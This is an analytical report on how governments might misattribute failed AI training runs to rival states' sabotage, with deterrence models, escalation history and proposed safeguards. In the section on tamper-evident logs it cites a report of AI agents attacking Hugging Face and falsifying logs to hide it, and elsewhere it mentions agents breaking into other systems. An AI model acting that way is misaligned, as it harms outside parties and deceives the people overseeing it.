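Each state's chance of escaping blame depends on what the others do. In an invented example, state B has a 20% chance of sabotaging a developer in a given year and state A has a 5% chance, and they never both attack in the same year. A suspicious change to the code again turns up after half of all attacks by either state and in 5% of years without one. When the developer's government finds such a change, the probability that B is guilty is 62%. If the government retaliates whenever it is more than 50% sure which state is guilty, it will retaliate against B.

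If A becomes as aggressive as B, with a 20% chance of attacking, the same evidence implies a 43% probability that A was the attacker, 43% that B was, and 13% that the failure was an accident. The government is now surer that somebody attacked it, but it no longer has enough evidence against either state to retaliate. B is therefore less likely to face retaliation and has more reason to attack, even though it has changed nothing itself.

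In Baliga and colleagues' model, one attacker becoming more aggressive never makes the others attack less and can make them all attack more. The effect has a limit because suspicion is relative, so the attackers can't all become less suspect at once. Wolitzky told MIT News that if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

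A state that declares a policy of sabotaging AI projects could give others the same kind of cover. In an extension of the model, one attacker can disguise itself as another. It has most to gain from imitating aggressive states and states whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. The paper cites an American report that Russian hackers used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East to hide their origin.

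### When better detection weakens deterrence

Some improvements in detection make attacks more likely. In one of Baliga and colleagues' hypothetical examples, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of the attacks by either country. It can see two warning signs, the first usually indicating an attack by Israel and the second always indicating one by Saudi Arabia, so it retaliates after either. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%.

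Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce the second sign, so they look like Saudi attacks. At the old attack rates, the probability that an attack with that sign came from Saudi Arabia would now be only 38%, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia can then attack freely. Because some of its attacks produce the first sign, the probability that an attack with the first sign came from Israel falls from 76% to 62%, and Iran stops retaliating after that sign too. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates, although it misses fewer attacks than before.

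In a second example, North Korea is the only suspect. The United States learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, and finds it in a quarter of their attacks. When the snippet is missing, American officials have more reason to think an alarm is false, so they retaliate less often. North Korea responds by attacking 33% of the time instead of 25%. An AI developer that discovered a rival's favourite tool could make the same mistake if it treated the tool's absence as a sign of innocence.

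Some other improvements never weaken deterrence in the model. These include detecting more of a state's attacks without increasing the risk of blaming anyone else for them, and reducing false alarms. When fewer accidents look like attacks, each remaining alarm is stronger evidence of an attack, and attacking adds more to a state's risk of retaliation. AI developers could therefore help deter sabotage by diagnosing ordinary faults better, even if they caught no more saboteurs.

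A defender can also do better by committing in advance to how it will respond, but committing to retaliate after every warning sign would be a mistake. In another of the examples, the defender may see a weak or a strong warning sign. Without a prior commitment, it retaliates half the time after either one. The best commitment is to retaliate 75% of the time after the strong sign and never after the weak one. The higher chance of retaliation after a strong sign deters more attacks, so a weak sign is more likely to be a false alarm. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) add in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate.

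### The blame game

Edwards and colleagues, who include the political scientist Robert Axelrod, ask when a victim should blame anyone at all. Their model has one attacker and one victim. The attacker may be vulnerable, which means that blame would hurt it, or it may be beyond the victim's reach. The victim may or may not know which. An uninformed victim blames the attacker if

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

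Here v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, g is what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is what it loses by blaming one it can't hurt, and n is what it loses by doing nothing. The article's conclusion gives a different formula, but this one follows from the payoffs.

If C is 10, g is 6 and n is 2, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure. If public anger makes doing nothing worse, raising n to 6, the threshold falls to 25%, even though the evidence is the same. A government whose leading AI company had just lost an expensive training run could face that kind of pressure.

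In this model, an attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame always attacks, however good the victim's investigators are. Edwards and colleagues therefore think that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. To deter a vulnerable attacker, the victim has to reduce what the attacker gains or make blame more damaging. But they think peace would be more stable if both sides improved their attribution, and that a large imbalance can increase the risk of conflict. Baliga and colleagues also find that better attribution doesn't always help, because its effect depends on which kind of error it reduces.

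In the blame game, an accident can also break the peace between two states. If the victim wrongly believes that the other state attacked it, and its threshold for blame is low enough, it will blame that state. The accused state must then decide whether to respond.

### How well the assumptions fit AI projects

Both articles use historical cases as illustrations and do not test their models statistically. Some of their assumptions fit covert sabotage of AI training better than others.

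| Assumption | Where it appears | Fit with AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties could be guilty | Baliga and colleagues | Good, but threats against a state may not deter an employee with a grievance |
| Warning signs can appear without an attack | Baliga and colleagues | Good, because large training runs fail so often |
| The victim knows that there was an attack | Edwards and colleagues, in the main game | Poor for covert sabotage, good for a drone strike |
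| Attackers know how well the victim can detect and identify them | Baliga and colleagues | Doubtful, because even developers don't know how much sabotage their tests would miss |
| Attackers and defenders are different states | Baliga and colleagues | Poor, because two rivals could each sabotage the other |
| Punishing an innocent state does the victim more harm than good | Baliga and colleagues | Doubtful in a race for dominance |

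Baliga and colleagues say that their results would also hold if attackers had only a rough idea of the defender's abilities. Their last assumption, that the defender always loses by hitting an innocent state, is harder to relax. It gives the defender a reason to find the right culprit, but a government in an AI race might gain from damaging its main rival's project even if that rival was innocent. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state would sabotage any project that it saw as an imminent threat. An unexplained failure could then give the government an excuse for an attack it already wanted to make, and better evidence about the cause of the failure would do little to prevent the attack.

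The model also applies to MAIM if the roles are reversed, with the state racing for superintelligence as the attacker and the saboteur as the defender. The racing state weighs what it would gain by racing against the extra risk of sabotage. If it expects a 60% risk when it races and 5% when it holds back, restraint lowers the risk by 55 percentage points. But if it holds back and its smaller projects keep failing by accident, and it blames a rival, it may come to expect a 50% risk even with restraint. Restraint then seems to lower the risk by only 10 points. The racing state doesn't have to know which rival would sabotage it, but it does have to believe that the sabotage would stop if it held back, and false alarms can destroy that belief.

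Neither model covers what happens after the victim retaliates. Baliga and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that misattribution might sometimes prevent a conflict from spreading, because a state that can't tell who struck it may not strike back. But under a declared threat of sabotage, an innocent state that was attacked would already have an obvious suspect.

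## How a wrong accusation can start an escalating exchange

A government that wrongly blames a rival for a failed training run may secretly damage one of the rival's runs in return. The rival then has a real attack to retaliate against, and the exchange can escalate. Cyber exchanges between states have seldom escalated this way, but few of them involved stakes as high as a contest for AI dominance.

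### Opposite warnings about retaliation

Jervis's 1976 book describes two models of how wars begin. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, each involves a government that adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply. In the spiral model, the government threatens or punishes a state that mainly wants to be safe, and the frightened state hits back. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions to an aggressive state, which takes them for weakness and demands more. Good Authority, a political science website, gives the classic example of Munich in 1938, when British prime minister Neville Chamberlain hoped that giving Hitler part of Czechoslovakia would satisfy him.

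Jervis thought the right model depends on what the other side wants. After a suspicious failure, a government also has to consider that there may have been no attack. In the table, A is the state whose run failed and B is the state it suspects.

| Cause of the failure | If A retaliates | If A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| An accident | B suffers an unprovoked attack | A loses nothing beyond the run |
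| Sabotage by B, which fears A's project | B becomes more afraid and may attack again | B may calm down if A's project seems less threatening |
| Sabotage by B, which wants to dominate | B may stop, if the retaliation hurts enough | B may take A for weak and attack again |

If the failure was an accident, there is no attacker for restraint to encourage. The argument that weakness invites further attacks therefore becomes less convincing as an accident becomes more likely. State A might still want to impress other states that are watching, but it would be doing so by punishing an innocent state.

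### From a failed run to an exchange of attacks

Suppose that neither A nor B has ever sabotaged the other. An exchange could begin like this:

1. A's run fails because of a software bug. The engineers can't find it, and A's government blames B.
2. A secretly corrupts one of B's runs and makes the damage look like a hardware fault.
3. B's engineers either take the damage for a fault and repair it, or recognise an attack. In the second case, B considers the attack unprovoked.
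4. B corrupts A's next run in return.
5. A's investigators find clear traces of B's attack. A takes them as proof that B caused the first failure too, and prepares something more damaging.

A's conclusion is much too confident. In a hypothetical example, A is 60% sure that B is a saboteur before B attacks. A hostile B would have an 80% chance of attacking A's next run, and an innocent B that had just suffered A's reprisal would have a 40% chance of hitting back. The attack is twice as likely if B is hostile, so A should become 75% sure.

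But A designed its reprisal to look like a fault. If A assumes that B never noticed the reprisal, it will see no reason for an innocent B to attack, and may put the chance of such an attack at only 2%. The likelihood ratio then rises to 40, and A becomes 98% sure that B is guilty. The officials who assess B's attack may not even know about A's reprisal. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), point out that because of secrecy within governments, very few people know both which attacks their country has suffered and which it has carried out.

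The exchange is easiest to stop before A retaliates. A's engineers may find the bug, or its government may wait for better evidence or ask B for an explanation. B's denial will be weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty state would also deny sabotage.

The exchange can also stop with B. If B mistakes the damage for an accidental fault, it has no one to retaliate against, at least until it discovers the truth. If B recognises the attack, it may restore a checkpoint, lose a few days of work and decide that retaliation isn't worth the risk. If B is unsure who attacked it, it may hold back, or it may attack a third state and widen the conflict.

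Once A has retaliated, finding the bug is no longer enough to end the dispute, because B now has a genuine grievance. A can stop attacking, but it can't explain its mistake without admitting that it sabotaged an innocent state. A may prefer to say nothing, and B may then expect another attack.

In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky use mathematical models to examine when such conflicts end. The models suggest that the two sides eventually cooperate again if the misleading evidence is public, but can get trapped in conflict if it is private. In the private case, conflict may also come and go in cycles if the two sides have limited memories. The evidence from a failed training run is usually private, because the developer keeps its logs secret.

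Healey and Jervis describe a real exchange that may have started with a wrong accusation. In 2016 newspapers published the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies that embarrassed people close to President Vladimir Putin. According to American intelligence agencies, Putin was convinced the United States was behind the leak, which was partly why he interfered in that year's American election. American military hackers later disrupted the main Russian "troll farm", which spread propaganda online.

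The source of the papers remains anonymous, and there is no public evidence that the American government was responsible. Putin's belief can explain only part of what followed, because Russia had other reasons to interfere and its hackers had broken into Democratic Party computers before the papers appeared. The leak could have influenced the decision to publish stolen emails, but not the original break-in.

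### The risk over a year

Even a small chance of retaliation adds up if false alarms are common. In another invented example, a state has four false alarms a year, and each has a 5% chance of leading to retaliation. The chance of at least one wrongful reprisal that year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If two states are in this position, there are eight false alarms a year, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

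Over ten years, the risk for one state would reach 87%. The 5% figure may well be too high, because governments mostly avoided even a formal accusation in the cases of suspected sabotage since the Maine. If each false alarm had only a 1% chance of causing retaliation, the yearly risk would be about 4% for one state and 8% for two.

The calculation also treats each alarm as independent of the others. But one reprisal could make both governments more suspicious and another reprisal more likely. A government that discovered it had punished an innocent state might instead become more careful.

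### Iran after Stuxnet

A missed attack can lead to the same kind of exchange years later, when the victim discovers what happened. Iran is the best-known example, although it was answering a real attack. Healey and Jervis say that Iran's hackers targeted dissidents almost exclusively before Stuxnet, and that Iran then hurried to build up its ability to attack other countries. The general in charge of the US Air Force's cyber forces said that Stuxnet provoked a reaction from Iran.

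In August 2012, malware called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. From that September into 2013, attackers repeatedly flooded American banks' websites with traffic. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with attacking 46 financial institutions between late 2011 and mid-2013. They said the men worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They also said one of the men had gained access to the control system of a small dam in New York state in 2013. Iran denied responsibility for the attacks.

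The strongest public evidence of a link to Stuxnet is a leaked National Security Agency memo from April 2013. According to the memo, intercepted communications indicated that the attacks on banks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action could include Stuxnet, but it could also include sanctions. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the SWIFT payment network cut off many Iranian banks.

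Iran also had a more recent cyberattack to avenge, because malware had erased data in its own oil industry in April 2012. According to the memo, Iran may have learned from that attack before it attacked Aramco. The groups that claimed the attacks gave other motives. One blamed Saudi policy in countries such as Syria and Bahrain, and the other objected to an online video that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. These stated motives may have been a cover. Iran might have built up its cyber forces even without Stuxnet, since mass protests in 2009 had already given the government a reason to invest in them.

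Stuxnet therefore probably contributed to the attacks of 2012 and 2013, but no one can say how much. The delay also made the connection hard for the American public to see. When Defence Secretary Panetta spoke about the Aramco attack in October 2012, he warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The United States had never acknowledged Stuxnet, so officials could hardly discuss in public whether Iran was retaliating.

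An AI developer that discovered an old attack might have the same delayed reaction. It would also have reason to re-examine every unexplained failure since the attack, including many that were accidents. If it blamed the known attacker for all of them, many of its accusations would be wrong.

### When an investigation looks like an attack

The search for a culprit can alarm an innocent state even if nobody retaliates. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan argues that states break into each other's networks partly for defence, to learn what the other side's hackers are planning. A state that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder is only gathering information or preparing an attack, because the same access can serve both purposes. The state may respond with intrusions of its own.

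After one of its training runs failed, A's intelligence agencies would have an obvious reason to break into B's AI companies and look for evidence of sabotage. If B found them there, it might conclude that A was about to sabotage B's training. B might even see A's complaints about the failed run as an excuse for doing so.

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes similar dangers for nuclear weapons. In a 2020 article on inadvertent escalation, he identifies three ways in which a state might wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces are under cyberattack. It could mistake spying for an attack, find malware that had spread to its nuclear systems by accident from other military systems, or blame its main opponent for a third party's attack. A state that feared losing its weapons could then be tempted to use them first.

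A training cluster doesn't control nuclear weapons, so Acton's argument applies only indirectly. The risk would be greater if armed forces used the same cloud company as an AI developer, because malware meant for a training run might reach military systems. A government might also come to see its most advanced AI project as essential to its defence and react to an intrusion accordingly.

Beckerman, a political scientist at Durham University, doubts that cyber operations create such a dilemma. In a 2022 article, she criticises "catastrophism" about it and argues that the feared outcome would contradict the logic behind most security strategy. The record of past cyberattacks mostly supports her scepticism.

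### How often states answer a cyberattack

Brandon Valeriano and several co-authors have compiled the most widely used data on cyber conflict between rival states. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 publicly documented operations between 2000 and 2016. Only 89 (33%) drew a cyber response within a year, and states that responded usually matched the severity of the original attack. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and 25 of the other 35 involved American countermeasures against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking.

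In the invented example, if B answered wrongful reprisals at the same rate, the yearly chance of a wrongful reprisal that drew a response would be about 12%, compared with 34% for any wrongful reprisal between the two states.

Escalation to military force is rarer still. In Duck of Minerva's *Cyber Spillover* (2014), Valeriano and Ryan Maness linked three of 110 cyber incidents from 2001 to 2011 to a military dispute, meaning a use, display or threat of force. Only one of the three, Russia's hacking of Georgian websites in 2008, came before the dispute, and they doubt that it caused the war that followed.

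Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the data, which covers 433 incidents up to 2020. Espionage made up 61% of them, and only 10.7% were attacks meant to degrade or destroy something. No incident scored above six on a severity scale of one to ten. The article also mentions Iran's destructive attack on Albania in 2022. Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause in response, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

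These figures are good evidence that states usually respond mildly to a known cyberattack. They are weaker evidence about an exchange that starts with an accident, because the data can't show whether an attacker believed it was retaliating. If A secretly retaliated against B after an accident, the reprisal would count as a new attack. Some of the 272 operations could have been wrongful reprisals of this kind.

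The data also leave out sabotage that victims mistook for faults, and a one-year limit can miss delayed responses. The attacks on American banks, for example, were at their worst more than two years after Stuxnet did most of its known damage. Researchers also disagree on how to measure escalation. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) notes that many studies use substitutes, such as the number or severity of incidents, and few use transparent rules.

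### Why states hold back

The limits of cyber weapons may explain some of the restraint. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that a state may not have a suitable weapon ready when a crisis begins, and that the weapon's effects are uncertain and often modest. Using it can also reveal a weakness that the target then repairs, or end access that the attacker wanted for spying. A military response to such limited damage would usually seem excessive. In their later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, they add that secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down (Erica Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan).

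Austin Carson argues in his book *Secret Wars* that rival governments sometimes keep quiet about each other's covert operations because publicity would create pressure to respond. During the Korean War, the United States knew that Soviet pilots were fighting its aircraft but did not publicise it, which helped both sides avoid a wider war. If A's sabotage stayed secret, B's leaders could likewise accept the loss without looking weak to their own public.

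If A wrongly suspects sabotage and keeps both its suspicion and its reprisal secret, nobody outside its government can point out the mistake. After the American outages of November 2026, by contrast, suppliers, officials and journalists could examine the evidence and argue about it in public.

Cyber operations can also replace more violent ones. Healey and Jervis give the example of June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyberattack on Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with violence. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) describes simulations and surveys that also suggest cyber operations can offer a way out of a crisis.

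Public opinion may make restraint easier. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave almost 1,100 Americans descriptions of an attack on the country's infrastructure, varying the method and the damage. They report in Good Authority that 42% supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack that killed thousands, compared with 55% when a conventional attack did the same harm and 62% when a nuclear attack did. The difference suggests that people see cyberattacks as less serious, though 42% is still a large minority.

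Doubt about the culprit has a similar effect, but it protects an unpopular suspect less. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans found less support for retaliation when attribution was less certain. Respondents gave the benefit of the doubt more readily to allies than to rivals. *Responding to uncertainty*, another survey experiment, argues that the certainty and timing of attribution affect support for retaliation more than the type of attack or the damage.

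These surveys asked ordinary Americans about hypothetical attacks. Leaders responding to covert sabotage may never have to consult the public, and they would know more about the evidence and the risks. A rival in AI development would also be the kind of suspect that respondents were less willing to excuse.

### If a lost run could decide the contest

The evidence for restraint comes mostly from spying, disruption and damage that the victim could withstand. Leaders might react differently if they believed the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others. Suppose A thinks it is three months ahead of B and loses six weeks of training. The damage could look modest on a scale based on physical destruction, but A would have lost half its lead.

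Healey and Jervis think cyber operations relieve pressure in calm periods and add to it in an acute crisis. If war or defeat seems close, a state has more reason to strike first, especially because the weaknesses its cyber weapons exploit may soon disappear. They also see a danger in Kreps and Schneider's finding, because an attacker that expects Americans to take a cyberattack less seriously may be more willing to try one.

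The Lonergans' explanation may also fit sabotage of AI projects poorly, because it depends partly on cyberattacks having limited effects. If sabotage can decide the contest, one of the main reasons for past restraint no longer holds. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* argues, based on hypothetical scenarios, that the risk of escalation is greatest when a cyber operation affects a state's ability to fight. A government could easily see its leading AI project as part of that ability.

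In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how deterrence by sabotage could lead to military strikes. As AI projects improve their defences, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving a rival with only missiles to threaten them. The rival might then strike a data centre, wrongly believing that the most advanced AI system was training there. But the two philosophers also think that an unrestrained race would increase the risk of nuclear war, and they don't claim to know which danger is greater.

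There is some evidence that states show restraint even when the stakes are high. Iran and North Korea both regarded their weapons programmes as vital, but neither is known to have answered suspected American sabotage with military force. But both were much weaker than the United States, which gave them a strong reason to avoid war. China is closer to the United States in strength. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, which considers a possible crisis over Taiwan, says there is no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed peers.

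*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game in which 580 players faced a simulated crisis. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some knew that their own systems were vulnerable. Fear of this weakness did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. Teams that were too confident in their cyber weapon were a greater danger because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The players risked nothing real, and the game was not about AI training. Still, the results suggest that a government that is unsure why a training run failed may be less dangerous than one that is wrongly confident in its explanation or in its ability to retaliate without consequences.

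## Measures that make misattribution less likely

A wrong accusation is easiest to correct before anyone retaliates, so most safeguards are meant to improve the diagnosis of a failed training run or slow the response to it. AI developers already use some of them, because faults are expensive even when nobody suspects sabotage. Most measures that require cooperation between rival governments have been proposed but not implemented.

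| Measure | Error it mainly reduces | Main cost | How far tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of faults and their causes | False alarms and missed attacks | Staff time | Large developers keep them, and a few publish totals |
| Regular tests of chips for silent errors | False alarms | Idle chips | Common at large companies |
| Repeating selected training steps | Missed attacks and false alarms | Extra computation | Google does it for steps that look odd |
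| Logs that reveal later changes | Missed attacks and misidentification | Little, apart from outside storage | Common on the web; little published about training |
| Joint review by reliability and security staff | Missed attacks and false alarms | Delay and idle servers | Little published |
| Waiting before an accusation | False alarms and misidentification | A real attacker goes unanswered for longer | Governments often wait, without a fixed rule |
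| Independent investigation | Misidentification and false alarms | Loss of secrets | Proposed in 2017 for cyberattacks |
| Incident channel between governments | False alarms | Each side learns of the other's failures | Agreed by the US and China in September 2026 |
| Inspection of AI projects | Errors about a rival's progress | Exposure of data centres | Not tried for this purpose |
| Promise not to sabotage covertly | False alarms | Loss of a weapon | Not tried for AI projects |

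### Better evidence inside the company

A developer that records only the number of failures can easily miss a small change. Meta listed the cause as unknown for seven of the 678 unexpected stops in its later job. If a saboteur had added 13 stops that nobody could explain, the total would have risen by 2%, well within normal variation, but the number of unexplained stops would have almost tripled. If seven is the true average and the stops are independent, fewer than one run in 10,000 would reach 20 unexplained stops by chance. A single run can't establish the average, so the developer needs records from several runs on similar equipment. Its engineers also have to write "unknown" when they don't know the cause, instead of the most plausible one.

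Engineers will report their mistakes only if they don't expect to be punished for it. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA runs it because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise pilots, would get fewer honest reports. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly, but this protection doesn't cover crimes. An AI developer could similarly let staff report mistakes to a team with no say over their pay or jobs.

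Regular testing of chips catches some faults before they can spoil a run and raise suspicion. In 2022 Meta described how it tests its ordinary servers during maintenance and in short bursts alongside normal work. A training cluster is harder to test this way because every pause holds up the run. If a chip passes a test and later produces errors, the pass is only weak evidence of sabotage, because Nvidia's diagnostic program missed 30% of such faults at ByteDance.

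Google's system for Gemini 2.5 repeated about one training step in 400, but it chose steps whose measurements looked odd. A careful saboteur would keep the measurements normal. If the developer also repeats some steps at random, the saboteur can't know which ones to avoid. Suppose it repeats a share p of all steps and the saboteur has corrupted k of them. The chance of repeating at least one corrupted step is

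1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each training step has a 0.25% chance of being repeated, the chance of repeating at least one corrupted step is 22% when 100 steps are corrupted and 92% when 1,000 are. This adds about 0.25% to the computation. Like any replay, it needs clean machines and closely matching results. Repeating a step doesn't reveal poisoned data, because the second calculation uses the same data as the first.

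A tamper-evident log protects the records themselves. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own text and from the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If an intruder alters an old entry, its hash changes and so does every later one. The intruder could recalculate them all, so the developer regularly sends the newest hash to someone outside the company, who can expose the change. Web browsers rely on public logs built on a similar principle to catch fraudulent security certificates. As an example of the danger to ordinary logs, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their attack on Hugging Face by falsifying logs. But a tamper-evident log can't stop an intruder from writing a new false entry.

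Security staff can use this evidence only if they hear about the failure before somebody wipes the machine. Restarting fixed 23% of the failures in ByteDance's 19 large jobs without anyone learning the cause. At that rate, a run like Llama 3's would have about 96 such failures in 54 days, or nearly two a day. If the developer set aside one suspect server for a day each time, about two of the run's 2,048 servers would be idle on average, or 0.1%. Setting aside a group of eight servers each time would raise this to 0.7%. Published accounts of large training runs mostly cover finding and replacing faulty machines, and give little guidance on when engineers should call in security staff. An OpenAI server that was overloaded in July 2026 shows why they should, since it turned out to have an unauthorised account on it.

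### Who decides, and how soon

The developer knows its own systems best, but it can't see a foreign government's plans and often has a stake in the conclusion. It should therefore report what failed, what it has ruled out and what it still can't explain, and let others determine whether it was a foreign attack. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the American investigation of a significant cyber incident, with support from the intelligence agencies. The president decides how to respond. In the Illinois water pump case, a local office skipped these steps and wrongly announced an attack based on one login.

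Each agency should also say how confident it is, because agencies may disagree. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. A government that hears only the average of such views, or only the most confident one, loses useful information.

The more harm a response would do if the suspicion were wrong, the more confident a government should be before choosing it. It needs more evidence to question the suspected state privately than to search the servers, and far more to retaliate. If hitting an innocent state would do nine times as much harm as leaving a real attack unanswered, the government should be more than 90% sure before it retaliates. It would do well to set such thresholds before a crisis, while nobody is demanding immediate action.

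Waiting usually does less harm after a failed training run than after a military attack. The developer can restore a checkpoint, change passwords and move to clean machines without knowing who was responsible, and retaliation three months later would hurt a guilty state about as much as retaliation the next day. Officials corrected the Illinois report after 12 days, and a detailed explanation of the American ground stop took 18 days, so a rule against retaliating within 30 days would have left time for both, though it would not have helped after the sinking of the Maine.

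There are good arguments against delaying a response. If the failure was sabotage, the attacker may strike again. Other states may take the silence for weakness, and a government that believes its rival is weeks from superintelligence may feel it has no time to wait. But the government could act on that fear of the rival's progress without proof that the rival caused the failure, and it should not treat the fear as proof.

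The American government still depends heavily on what companies tell it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that in December 2026 the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. The companies' controls are meant to keep models from unexpectedly getting into other systems. If the auditors also examined unexplained training failures, officials would get a second opinion from someone with less at stake than the manager of the failed run.

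### Independent investigators

An accusation from the victim's own government will rarely convince the accused. In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), Davis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical and policy experts from companies, universities and research institutes. It would investigate major cyberattacks at the victim's request and publish its evidence and its level of confidence. Governments would be excluded from membership so that none could steer the findings. No such body appears to exist.

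Secrecy would make the proposed consortium's work harder. A victim would have to show its private software to outside experts, many of whom might work for its competitors. Intelligence agencies would seldom hand over intercepted messages, so the consortium might establish how an attack worked but be unable to name the state behind it. To investigate a failed training run, it would also need specialists in chips and training software, because hacking experts might not recognise an unusual hardware fault.

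Even a careful international inquiry may not persuade the other side. In March 2010 the South Korean warship Cheonan broke in two and sank, killing 46 sailors. South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and after about eight weeks the team blamed a North Korean torpedo, parts of which it had recovered from the seabed. North Korea denied the attack, and China never endorsed the finding. The UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming the culprit. Such an inquiry can still be useful if it persuades allies and undecided states, or if it finds an accidental cause and gives the victim's government a reason to drop its accusation.

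### The UN norm

In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary rules for state conduct in cyberspace. Under one of these rules, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context, its consequences and the difficulty of attribution. The UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the rules. In 2021 another group of experts added that the victim's assessment could include the results of consultations with the other states concerned.

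The norm discourages both false alarms and misidentification. It is easy for governments to accept but weak, because it sets no minimum level of confidence, does not require them to publish evidence and lets each government judge its own compliance. Its practical value for AI may be that a state accused of sabotaging a failed training run could cite a rule its accuser has already accepted and ask to be consulted first.

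### The US–China incident channel

At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed the agreement the next day but used the term AI. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

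These short statements don't define what counts as an incident or name the offices that would send and receive messages. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of the channel as a plan.

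Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. There is no public sign that the channel has opened or that either side has used it. The leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

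Most discussion of the channel concerns AI systems that cause harm abroad. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In both cases, the country the AI came from would send the warning. But after a failed training run, the victim would need to start the conversation by asking whether the other side was involved. The channel would help with false alarms only if its rules allowed such questions.

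Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, a government could use it to say that an action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that the action is still under investigation might be most useful in the first days after a failure, when officials often don't know the cause.

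The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. It is staffed around the clock and sends short notifications in a fixed format. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that those messages concern weapons the governments control, whereas private companies hold most of the information about advanced AI. Some of the year's hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them. Triolo likewise thinks both countries would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

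A communication channel also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile attack, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The other side must be willing to answer, too. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

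### Clear ladders and inspections

To prevent mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues, who support MAIM, propose a widely understood escalation ladder and formal understandings that nobody will fortify data centres, because even rumours of such work could cause alarm. They add that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spying to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory.

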